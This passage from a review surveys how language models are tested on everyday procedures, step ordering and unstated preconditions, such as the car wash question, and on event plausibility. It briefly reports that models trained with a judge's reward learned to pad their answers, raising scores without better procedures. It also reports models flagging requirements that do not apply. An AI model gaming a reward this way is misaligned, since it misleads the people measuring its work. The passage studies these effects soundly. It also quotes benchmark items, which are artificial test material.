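So some physical knowledge does seem to hold nearly everywhere, which fits Whiting and Watts's finding that people share physical facts more widely than social claims. But the question writers had picked these questions for being independent of culture, so their success cannot show how much of everyday knowledge is. In the other half, 60 percent of the questions were culturally specific, but that figure is no better as an estimate, because the organizers had encouraged such questions and gave them priority when choosing the final 100.

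A script usually has some steps that are the same everywhere and others that depend on the place. In any country, a restaurant cook must receive an order before preparing it, but whether diners pay before or after eating, and whether they tip, varies. An answer key can mark one answer for the first kind of step, but for the second, either the question must name the country or the key must accept several answers. SemEval's questions name the place, but both datasets ask about one fact at a time, so neither tests whether a model can put the steps of a Moroccan wedding in order.

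## Writing procedures, ordering steps and noticing unstated preconditions, 2021 to 2026

Multiple-choice tests require a test-taker to recognize one piece of a script, but someone who cooks dinner or explains to a friend how to rent a car has to think of the steps, put them in an order that works, and notice what must already be true before starting. Since 2021, researchers have tested models on each of these three abilities, and in 2026 a question about a car wash drew wide attention to the last.

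### Steps that can swap places

A list puts the steps of a script in a single order, even when people do some of them in different orders. *proScript* (Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) instead represents scripts as partial orders, in which an arrow from A to B means that A must happen before B. Steps with no chain of arrows between them can happen in either order, like gathering the ingredients for a cake and turning on the oven.

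The researchers took everyday goals from ROCStories (by searching for phrases such as "wanted to"), from DeScript and from a simulated household. For each goal, a worker on Mechanical Turk wrote five to seven essential steps, estimated how long each takes, and drew arrows showing which steps must come before others. Two other workers ordered the same steps, and the researchers kept only scripts on which workers agreed reasonably well. This left 6,414 scripts, with goals ranging from going to the bathroom to opening a small business. About two thirds of the training scripts are single chains of steps, so at this level of detail workers usually saw only one possible order.

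In one of the two tasks, a model gets the steps of a script in random order and has to draw arrows showing which steps must come before others. The score is an F-score over the arrows. Suppose the correct script for making tea has three arrows: from boiling the water to pouring it, from putting the tea bag in the cup to pouring, and from pouring to drinking. A model that draws a single chain (boil, tea bag, pour, drink) also has three arrows, and two of them are correct, for an F-score of 0.67. The score penalizes the model for treating an optional order as a required one, even though following the chain would still make a good cup of tea.

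| Who drew the arrows | F-score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random arrows) | 0.21 |
| T5, judging two steps at a time | 0.68 |
| T5, seeing all the steps, trained on 100 scripts | 0.52 |
| T5, seeing all the steps, trained on 3,252 scripts | 0.76 |
| People | 0.89 |

T5 also did well on Cosmos QA. The human score is slightly inflated because the researchers had already removed the scripts on which workers disagreed most.

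The other task was to write a script given only the goal and the number of steps. Two workers corrected each generated script, and the researchers counted the fewest edits needed to turn the original into the corrected version. Each edit adds, removes or replaces one step or one arrow. One generated script went straight from waiting for the plane to getting off it. Correcting this takes four edits: adding the step "get on the plane", removing the old arrow and drawing two new ones.

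Workers made an average of 4.97 edits to T5's scripts and 2.98 to scripts written by people. The gap is real but hard to interpret, because workers also edited scripts that had nothing wrong with them. Sakaguchi and colleagues examined about 40 corrected scripts from each source. Serious errors, such as getting out of the car before driving to the zoo, accounted for 32 percent of the corrections to T5's scripts and 10 percent of the corrections to people's. About two thirds of the corrections in both groups were matters of taste, such as whether someone who gets out of bed and goes to the kitchen must first open the bedroom door. Another 23 percent of the corrections to people's scripts made them worse.

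Most edits to T5's scripts changed the arrows between steps rather than the steps themselves, so the model was better at generating events than at ordering them. It was still a large improvement over fine-tuned GPT-2, which two years earlier had often failed to write one plausible sentence about a blog post.

### Procedures from the web

Having people correct every generated script is expensive, and 6,414 short scripts cover only a small part of what people do. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) collected procedures from existing web pages and trained a model to grade the answers.

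The researchers started with 980,000 pages that a classifier had labeled as tutorials, spread over 14 topics. GPT-4.1 extracted a goal and an ordered list of steps from each page that had them. The researchers dropped procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, and those that depended on a particular named thing or on clicking through software. GPT-4.1 then made each goal more specific and listed the things the steps use. The process produced 351,162 procedures and cost $5,717. The researchers set aside 500 procedures from each topic, 7,000 in all, as a test called How2Bench.

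The model under test gets the goal, the list of things and the required number of steps, and writes one short sentence per step. A judge model compares the sentences with the original steps and checks for critical failures, meaning anything that would prevent someone from reaching the goal or make the instructions unusable. One critical failure fails the whole procedure, and the score is the share of procedures with none. A procedure can differ from the original and still pass if it would work.

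In one How2Bench example, the goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. The model sensibly said to have a notary draft a notice, send it to the co-owners, keep the receipt and sign the sale. It failed because it left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to make an offer. Another model wrote a recipe for glazed nuts without cooking times or a clear heat setting. The recipe is close to everyday knowledge, but few adults know the apartment rule, which also varies by country. How2Bench therefore tests a good deal of specialist knowledge along with scripts.

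The judge is the weak point of this design. When Chang and colleagues first asked people to mark critical failures, many flagged every difference from the original, and others missed obvious failures in fluent text. With better training, three people agreed moderately well on 200 procedures (0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5 matched their majority verdict on 83.0 percent of the procedures, and the small open model that the researchers trained to imitate GPT-5 did so on 80.5 percent. Individual people agreed with the others on 85 to 88 percent.

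The small judge caught 79.6 percent of the procedures that people had failed and passed 81.4 percent of those that people had passed. If those rates held for every model, a model whose true success rate is $p$ would score

$$0.814\,p + 0.204\,(1 - p),$$

so a flawless model would get about 81 percent and a hopeless one about 20. The rates evidently vary, since one model scored 14 percent, but the calculation shows why the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often instructions would work. The comparison itself seems sturdy. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each regraded the same answers, the ranking of models did not change.

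Scores rose steadily with a model's size and amount of training, and longer procedures were harder. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 38.5 percent. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and gets a reward for good answers, raised this to 48.6 percent when the judge provided the reward. Two other small models improved by similar amounts, and the gains remained when other judges did the scoring. But when training had no penalty for length, the models learned to write up to 50 percent more text than the original steps contained, which raised their scores without necessarily making the procedures better.

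Because the procedures come from public web pages, models may have already seen them in training. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of this contamination by training two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, on the source pages of some procedures up to ten times. The models came close to memorizing the pages. Perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty, fell from 10.4 to 1.4 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Yet when that version had to write short, usable versions of the procedures from those pages, its score rose only from 14.0 to 16.5 percent. The 32-billion-parameter version's score rose from 33.3 to 37.9 percent. Memorized answers would have raised a multiple-choice score far more.

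### Must this step come first?

Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *CaT-BENCH*, tested the ordering of steps separately from the writing of them. They used 57 recipes from a collection in which annotators had marked which steps depend on which. The questions ask whether one step must happen before, or after, another. In a recipe for strawberry shortcakes, the baker has to put the dough on a baking tray before moving the cakes to a rack to cool. Whipping the cream does not have to follow adding the sugar to the dough, although the recipe lists it later. There are 2,840 questions, and "yes" is the right answer to exactly half. (The total of 4,260 that the paper also gives apparently includes 1,420 more about recipes with two steps swapped.)

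The score is the average of the F-scores for "yes" and "no" answers. Random guessing scores about 0.50, and always answering "yes" scores 0.33.

| Model | Answer only | Answer, then explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o did no better than guessing when it gave only an answer. It recognized 92 percent of the real dependencies but only 19 percent of the pairs of steps that could happen in either order, so it mostly treated the order on the page as necessary. Most of the other models had the same bias.

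Asking GPT-4o to explain its answer afterwards helped it a great deal, which is odd because the explanation could not have changed an answer already given. The request itself must have changed how the model answered. When GPT-4o explained first and then answered, the usual way to get a model to reason, it scored only 0.60. With five worked examples and no explanations, it scored 0.68.

Workers rated GPT-4o's explanations from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.84. A stricter average, which counts an explanation as 0 if the answer was wrong, was 2.93. Most of the drop comes from the zeros, although Lal and colleagues took the lower average to mean that people did not agree with the model's reasoning. If GPT-4o was right on about 71 percent of the rated questions, as on the whole test, its explanations averaged about 4.1 for right answers and 3.1 for wrong ones. That would mean people mostly accepted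 the reasons for right answers and were neutral, on average, about the reasons for wrong ones, which is more worrying.

Of 50 wrong answers by GPT-4o, 40 percent involved a dependency that runs through intermediate steps. In one, GPT-4o answered that cooling the shortcakes does not depend on mixing the flour. The models also answered inconsistently when the same question was worded differently. When GPT-4o explained its answers, it gave the same answer to whether A must come before B and whether B must come after A only 67 percent of the time.

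OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, came out just before the paper. It scored 0.80 and gave matching answers to 85 percent of the paired questions, the best result on both measures, though it also leaned toward "yes". Models have improved so much since then that the 2024 scores don't show how well current models would do.

### Walk or drive?

Recipes state their steps, but some harder questions depend on a condition that nobody mentions. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts one posted on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. The writer wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 meters away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, but the answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In Schank and Abelson's terms, the car's presence is an entry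 condition of the script, like the customer's hunger and money in the restaurant script.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model for Opper, which gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 correctly chose "drive". On ten further tries, five models were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. A perfect score on ten tries does not prove that a model is always right, since a model that is right 74 percent of the time would get one about one time in twenty.

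Models that chose "walk" wrote that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on its single try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. On the ten later tries, it made the same argument but chose "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the car wash, but still recommended walking.

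Opper also had 10,000 people answer through Rapidata, a company that collects quick human judgments, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". The margin of error is under one percentage point, but it is unclear why the other 28.5 percent chose "walk". If everyone who missed the point guessed at random between the two options, only 43 percent noticed it. If nobody guessed, more than a quarter thought walking was right. People tapping one of two buttons for a company they don't know have little reason to think hard, so 71.5 percent is a poor estimate of how many would drive if it were their own car.

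### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge or an odd question

Models may answer wrongly because they don't know that a car has to be at the car wash, or because they know it but don't use it here. The question could also be a trick to which "walk" is a reasonable reply.

The argument that the question is a trick relies on Grice's rule that speakers cooperate. People don't normally ask questions with obvious answers, so a cooperative hearer will look for a reading on which the question makes sense, such as that the car is already at the car wash or that the speaker wants to go and ask about prices. Adding that the dirty car is in the driveway would rule these readings out. *The Car Wash Test*, an online essay, uses the same rule to argue that the question is not a trick. If the speaker mentions nothing unusual, the hearer should assume by default that the car is with its owner, that it runs,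 and that the owner wants it washed.

The essay's position is more convincing, at least for models. A model that had assumed the car was elsewhere could have said so, but the typical reply was about distance and fuel. One reply that does fit the other reading came from Claude Opus 4.5, which suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. That works if the car is already there.

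Lack of knowledge is also a poor explanation for these errors. Asked the same question ten times, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly four times, explaining that the car must be at the car wash, and recommended walking on other tries. The text around the question also matters. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "drive" and gave its reason in all 100 tries when short instructions on how to reason came before the question. It could not have done this without the relevant knowledge. When the same instructions sat inside a long prompt from a commercial product, it was right in none of 20 tries with one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

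The remaining explanation is that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to test this directly with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each includes numbers that invite a calculation. A program rewrote many of the requests to hide the problem better and selected those that a strong model got wrong, so the scores do not show how often models fail in ordinary use.

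Claude Opus 4.7 did best. It pointed out the problem and declined to continue on 54.8 percent of the requests. On 31.1 percent it carried out the task without mentioning the problem, and on 13.5 percent it noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. Across the 12 models, failures were more common on requests that contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues then retested the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone ahead anyway. When told about the problem, or asked about the relevant fact on its own, the models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues concluded that the failures come from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. The experiment supports this less than they suggest, because the models had already shown in these cases that they knew about the problem. Wu and colleagues did not retest the failures in which a model never mentioned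 the problem, which are the ones that could reveal ignorance. For Claude Opus 4.6, those failures made up 41.1 percent of all requests, and the retested cases made up 13.2 percent. The conclusion is probably still right for the car wash and slotted spoons, since these models can easily explain how both work.

### When "drive" is no better

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, pointed out that a correct answer is also ambiguous. A model may choose "drive" because the car has to be there or because the model tends to recommend driving. Telling these apart requires a version of the question in which the car isn't needed, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

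They began with seven models whose weights are public, so that they could read off the probabilities of the two answers without any written reasoning. The preference for walking at distance $d$ is

$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive}),$$

which is 0 when the two are equally likely. At 2.2, walking is about nine times as likely as driving. Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 meters away, by between 2.2 and 13.8.

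Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared the car wash with going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the place is near. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would choose "drive" at every distance. None of the seven behaved like that. Their preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as their preference for walking to the coffee shop, only from a lower starting point:

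$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) - \delta,$$

where the shift $\delta$ was between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. The six models that got the question wrong switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, but mainly because it had little enthusiasm for walking anywhere. For coffee 10 meters away its preference was only 0.9, and a shift of 2.5 was enough to turn that into "drive".

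These curves are consistent with models having the relevant knowledge but underusing it. The purpose of the trip moved every model's answer in the right direction, but in most models it didn't move the answer far enough. The curves only describe answers given without reasoning first, and reasoning can make the result better or worse. GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten tries in Opper's test, where it also had to give a reason.

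For a broader test that would also work on closed models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices. The two versions in each pair differ by a very small edit that reverses the sensible answer. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which people clearly agreed. The table shows how often each test-taker chose the more cautious option, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applied and when it didn't. A test-taker who always chose that option would have a difference of 0 between the two rates.

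| Test-taker | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18 percent of its answers it reported one that didn't apply. It would rank first of the ten models on the usual kind of test, which asks only questions where the requirement applies, but it ranked fourth by the difference between its rates of correct and false detections. The human scores are somewhat inflated because agreement among the same people determined which pairs stayed in the test.

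The models still had trouble when, as with the car wash, an object has to be at the destination. Pooled across the ten models, 73 percent of answers met this kind of requirement, compared with 92 to 100 percent for other kinds. GPT-5.4 did so in only 47 percent of its answers. When asked about crossing the street to have new tires put on a car, the models recommended driving 46 percent of the time on average.

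Li and colleagues gave four models three kinds of extra instruction, such as to list the necessary conditions before answering. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction reliably improved the difference, by 0.04. Listing conditions didn't change GPT-5.4's answers about real requirements, but it made the model report nonexistent ones about 5 percentage points more often. Wu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction helped a great deal on SaliTrap, but every SaliTrap request has something wrong with it, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

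The same problem can affect grading. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge and included the hidden requirement in its instructions, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the requirement no longer applied. When the instructions left the requirement out, it graded all 480 sampled answers correctly.

### A hundred teasers, and nine people

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) expands the car wash question into 100 questions, in 20 groups of five, with a different trap for each group. One question is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore to get a boat repaired. Other groups concern stereotypes, such as assuming that a surgeon is a man, and tricks of wording.

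The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, got 80.3 percent of its answers right and answered 74.0 percent of the questions correctly on every try. GPT-4o got 39.7 percent of its answers right. Tang describes ten tries per question but also counts 300 answers per model, which would mean three tries, and the scores are consistent with three. The questions most like the car wash question were one of the two hardest groups, averaging 40 percent across all models. Extended reasoning added only about 3 points overall and lowered scores in some groups.

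Tang argues that the models know the relevant facts but fail to use them. The evidence is weaker than Li and colleagues' because nearly every correct answer is the less obvious one and the questions have no paired versions. Tang also did not test people, reasoning that the questions are trivially easy for them, but that is doubtful for some of the questions. One asks whether someone whose internet is down should google troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The marked answer is to call, but many people would google the steps on their phone. The three questions that no model got right may reflect blind spots shared by all eight models or mistakes in the answer key, and distinguishing the two would require a human baseline.

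SimpleBench, a test from 2024, has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI, about objects in space and time, social situations and trick wording. Nine people with no special training averaged 83.7 percent.

| Test-taker | Score on SimpleBench |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview, at the launch in 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, late 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable, 2026 | 81.9% |
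| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | about 86% |
| People | 83.7% |

The launch score comes from an earlier version of SimpleBench's page, and Claude Fable 5.1's score comes from Tabbit, a site that collects benchmark results. By late November 2026, the test's makers had crossed out "Still Surpasses" in their claim that everyday human reasoning still surpasses frontier models.

The human score on SimpleBench was never precise enough to show when models overtook people. The nine people each answered 25 questions, about 225 answers in all, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points even ignoring differences in ability between people. Claude Fable's score of 81.9 percent was already within that margin. SimpleBench therefore no longer supports the claim that ordinary people beat the best models at everyday reasoning, and it is too small to show how far ahead the models now are, if they are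 ahead.

### Sixteen tries in a row

A high average score can hide occasional failures on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November, measures how often models get everything right. Its 544 easy prompts are grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

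The researchers started from elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the test is harder than the average everyday question. Little of it concerns script knowledge. Four families, or 16 prompts, cover commonsense and physical reasoning, and two more families cover cause and effect.

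The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a family of four prompts only if the model answers each one correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4, and one of the small, fast models scored 18.6 percent.

The drop to 85.8 percent looks worse than it is. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row with probability

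$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61.$$

The best models scored well above 61 percent, so their errors must cluster in a minority of families while they handle the rest reliably. In Opper's results, by contrast, 15 of the 53 models answered the car wash question correctly only some of the time.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misnaming the colors of letters in a neon sign, rather than to gaps in everyday knowledge. Longer reasoning improved the models' answers to text questions far more than their answers about pictures.

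## Whether the knowledge is represented in model weights, 2019 to 2026

Several researchers concluded from the car wash question that models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. This is a claim about what happens inside a model, so the model's answers are only indirect evidence for it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the weights, which stay fixed after training, and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes from its weights as it processes a text. The model computes these in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below.

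The statement that a model knows that diners pay before they leave can mean at least four things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives usual events a higher probability | Probabilities of sentences that differ only in how usual the event is | Whether the cause is knowledge of events or patterns among words |
| The activations contain the information | A simple classifier that reads it from them, including for new sentences | Whether the model uses it |
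| Particular weights affect the judgment | An edit to those weights that changes this judgment and leaves others alone | Whether the original judgment depended on those weights |
| One internal structure underlies many related judgments | A single change that alters all of them together | Which judgments count as related |

Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a classifier may find the information in a model's activations even though the model gives the wrong sentence a higher probability.

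### Missing words and sensational events

LAMA, introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni and colleagues, 2019), was the earliest large test of what language models had learned about the world without fine-tuning. It turned stored facts into sentences with one missing word and checked how high a model ranked the right word in a fixed vocabulary. One part of LAMA uses ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge, and has 11,458 facts of 16 types, according to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021). *BERTnesia* (2020) gives the example "Rocks are ___", where the right answer is "solid".

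*Entities as Experts* (2020) reports that the larger version of BERT put the right word first for 19.2 percent of the ConceptNet sentences and 32.3 percent of a set of encyclopedic facts. The lower figure probably understates what BERT had learned. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that a gap can have many correct fillers, since birds have both legs and eyes, but the scoring ignores most of them. LAMA also accepts only single-token answers, so it can hardly test knowledge of what a diner does after the meal.

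Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether models correct for what people leave unsaid. They extended Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murder with breathing to a range of actions, from everyday ones to ones that few people experience. For each action, they estimated how often it occurs in an American's lifetime, counted how often web text mentions it, and measured the probability a model assigns to the verb after phrases such as "The person is". If a model has overcome reporting bias, its probabilities should be closer to the real frequencies than the text counts are.

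None of the three models was closer to reality overall than the text counts. Shwartz and Choi measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It was 2.94 for the text counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models did better than the text on some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, and worse on others, such as breathing and thinking. They exaggerated dying even more than the text did. BERT's most likely verbs after "The person" were "wins", "died" and "dies", perhaps because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people.

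A weakness of the test is that the prompt "The person is" does not elicit estimates of how often things happen. People who know that everyone breathes would seldom continue the phrase with "breathing" either. The result shows that these models reproduced writers' habits, but it is weaker evidence that they lacked the information.

Shwartz and Choi also asked models to continue short descriptions of events. After "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," one model wrote that the water started running in a steady stream. A small GPT-2 wrote that "the fire broke out", and the largest GPT-2 wrote in one attempt that the man's blood was sprayed everywhere. The GPT models chose the right option on 58 to 61 percent of the development questions in COPA, the small test about cause and effect, compared with 55 percent for always giving the more common answer.

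Shwartz and Choi also tried Gordon and Van Durme's idea of learning from constructions like "but it didn't break". They scored sentences in which the expected outcome surprisingly fails to happen, but accuracy mostly fell. In one misleading example, a cook has no onions left and yet, strangely, does not cry. A model rated this as plausible because onions are associated with watering eyes, regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

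Some of these failures were due to the models' small size. The much larger GPT-3 did far better on COPA when Holtzman and colleagues compared the total probabilities of the answer options. But larger models can still have reporting bias, because it is in the training text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models amplified this bias about the colors of objects, by about 5 percent for objects with one typical color and 6 percent for those with several.

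### Comparing two sentences

A fairer test gives the model two sentences made of nearly the same words and checks which it finds more probable. Researchers call such sentences a minimal pair. The score is the difference in log probability,

$$\Delta = \log P(s_{\text{usual}}) - \log P(s_{\text{unusual}}),$$

and the model gets the pair right if $\Delta$ is above zero. The table works through a pair from Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, with invented probabilities for each word given the words before it. Both sentences begin with "The", which cancels out.

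| Position | The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First noun | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| "tutored" | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 3.3 |
| "the" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Second noun | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 40 |
| Product | $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | 6.7 |

The difference $\Delta$ is the natural logarithm of 6.7, or 1.9, so the model gets this pair right. It does so even though the unusual sentence has a 20-fold advantage at the first noun, because "boy" is a more common word than "nanny". A somewhat smaller effect of the second noun would have reversed the result. Counting correct pairs also discards the size of $\Delta$, so a narrow success counts as much as a clear one.

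Kauf and colleagues used this method on five models with public weights, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, released in 2023. None had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The main set has 128 pairs in which a person and an object swap roles, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which usually makes the event impossible. It also has 129 pairs in which two people or animals swap roles, which usually makes the event only unlikely. Another 395 pairs change the verb's object instead, so that an actor wins either an award or a battle.

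| Test-taker | Possible against impossible (128 pairs) | Likely against unlikely, roles swapped (129 pairs) | Typical against less typical object (395 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% | 91% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% | 89% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% | 93% |
| People | 100% | 95% | 99% |

In the main set, the human figures average about 23 ratings per sentence, which removes most individual raters' mistakes. Kauf and colleagues also dropped raters from that set who did not rate the possible sentences at least one point higher, on average, than their impossible versions. This filter partly explains the perfect human score in the first column. It affects the human score for unlikely events less, and every model is at least 11 points below that score.

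The models therefore have trouble mostly with events that could happen but usually don't, such as a diner paying before sitting down, and most script knowledge concerns events of this kind. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation, since writers describe unlikely events but hardly ever impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. Some of the errors were reasonable. In the main set, at least three of the five models failed on each of 19 pairs, and human ratings also contradicted the answer key on four of these. Other errors were plain mistakes, such as ranking a trainee teaching a craftsman above a craftsman teaching a trainee.

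Absolute probabilities were a poor measure of plausibility. A model's probabilities for the two versions of a sentence were strongly correlated (0.57 to 0.95), because a rare word lowers both. People's plausibility ratings for the two versions showed no such positive correlation. Replacing words with near-synonyms ("The instructor purchased the computer") hardly changed people's ratings, which correlated at 0.90 across the two wordings, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. If the scores mainly reflected knowledge of events, the wording should have mattered much less.

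Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) designed *Elements of World Knowledge* (EWoK) to reduce the effect of word frequency on test results. Each item has two contexts and two possible conclusions. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, it is now on his right, but if he turns right, it is on his left. A model has to give each conclusion a higher probability after the context that fits it. Because the same conclusion is scored after both contexts, a common word in it cannot favor either context. EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 areas, including spatial relations and whether people help or hinder each other. All 20 open models tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, did worse overall than people, and their results varied greatly between areas.

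### When the impossible word fits the topic

The possible sentence in a minimal pair is usually also the typical one, so a model could choose it because its words commonly occur together, without distinguishing the possible from the impossible. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated these properties in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. They used 154 sets of English sentences from an earlier experiment with human readers, with five endings in each set. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end in "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The first three are possible, but only "doctor" is typical. "Patient" and "medication" are related to the topic, while "guest" and "stamp" are not.

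The table gives the share of pairs in which a model gave the possible ending a higher probability, for the 40 models whose scores the paper lists and for one of them separately. All are base models, trained only to predict text, and none has more than 14 billion parameters.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Lowest and highest of 40 models | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
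| doctor | stamp | 96–100% | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 86–98% | 98% |
| patient | stamp | 87–99% | 97% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% | 79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% | 79% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% | 31% |

In the last row, the models preferred the impossible ending about two thirds of the time on average. Random guessing would give about 50 percent, so something other than possibility systematically influenced their choices, most likely how related each ending was to the topic. Mandarin sentences gave a similar result, with scores between 22 and 50 percent, though on only 57 pairs.

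More training did not lead models to prefer "guest" to "medication". Michaelov and colleagues followed ten versions of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. On "doctor" against "medication", the smallest finished at 61 percent and the largest at 92 percent. On "guest" against "medication", they finished at 30 and 29 percent. This is also evidence that reporting bias does not fully explain the models' errors. Cures discovered by medication must be about as rare in text as laptops that buy teachers, but the models preferred them to cures discovered by guests.

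The result is weaker evidence about whether the models could recognize an impossible event, because predicting the next word is a different task from judging a finished sentence. Relatedness affects human prediction too. In an experiment that Michaelov and colleagues describe, people read about a visit to an art museum and then about waiting in a long ___. Their reading showed that they expected "painting" more than "toothbrush", although both are impossible there. People can still reject a word that the topic has made them half expect. Finding out whether these models contain enough information to do the same would require examining their activations. The scored words also differ in frequency, which Michaelov and colleagues found to affect accuracy independently.

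In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) asked much stronger models for a judgment instead of reading their probabilities. They used a language model to write sets of four sentences in which only the person changes. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina. The four sentences are meant to be clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible, in that order. GPT-5.1 produced sets that passed every check for 16.7 percent of 60 verbs with a basic prompt, and for 75.0 percent when it had room to reason and feedback from a second model. "Pay" was one of the two hardest verbs because paying is not an occupation.

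Eight psycholinguistics students rated 120 of the sentences. Pairs of students had an average agreement of 0.529 (1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-5.1's agreement with the students was 0.530, so by this measure the model judged everyday plausibility as well as another student would have. GPT-5.1 was also the most accurate of the six models tested on the "somewhat implausible" sentences, but it labeled only 57 percent of them correctly. This is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, because the students' own ratings barely supported the label. Their ratings for these sentences averaged 2.58 on a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible), where the midpoint is 2.5. As a group, the students were undecided about whether, for example, a hockey player might catch the ball.

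GPT-5.1's agreement with people is consistent with the failure of the smaller models. Baghel and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 detailed instructions and let it reason at length, so its answers may draw on information that next-word probabilities do not reflect. The probability comparison is also hard to run on the strongest models, because their developers keep the weights private.

### Reading plausibility from activations

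To find out whether a model's activations contain some information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the activations. Kauf and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of their models to tell plausible sentences from implausible ones. Each probe received one list of numbers per sentence, taken from a token that summarizes the whole sentence, and could only compute a weighted sum of them, which limited it to fairly simple patterns. They trained each probe on nine tenths of the sentences and tested it on the rest, repeated this ten times, and always kept the two versions of a sentence together in either the training or the test set. As a ceiling, they used the accuracy of a classifier given the average human rating instead of the activations.

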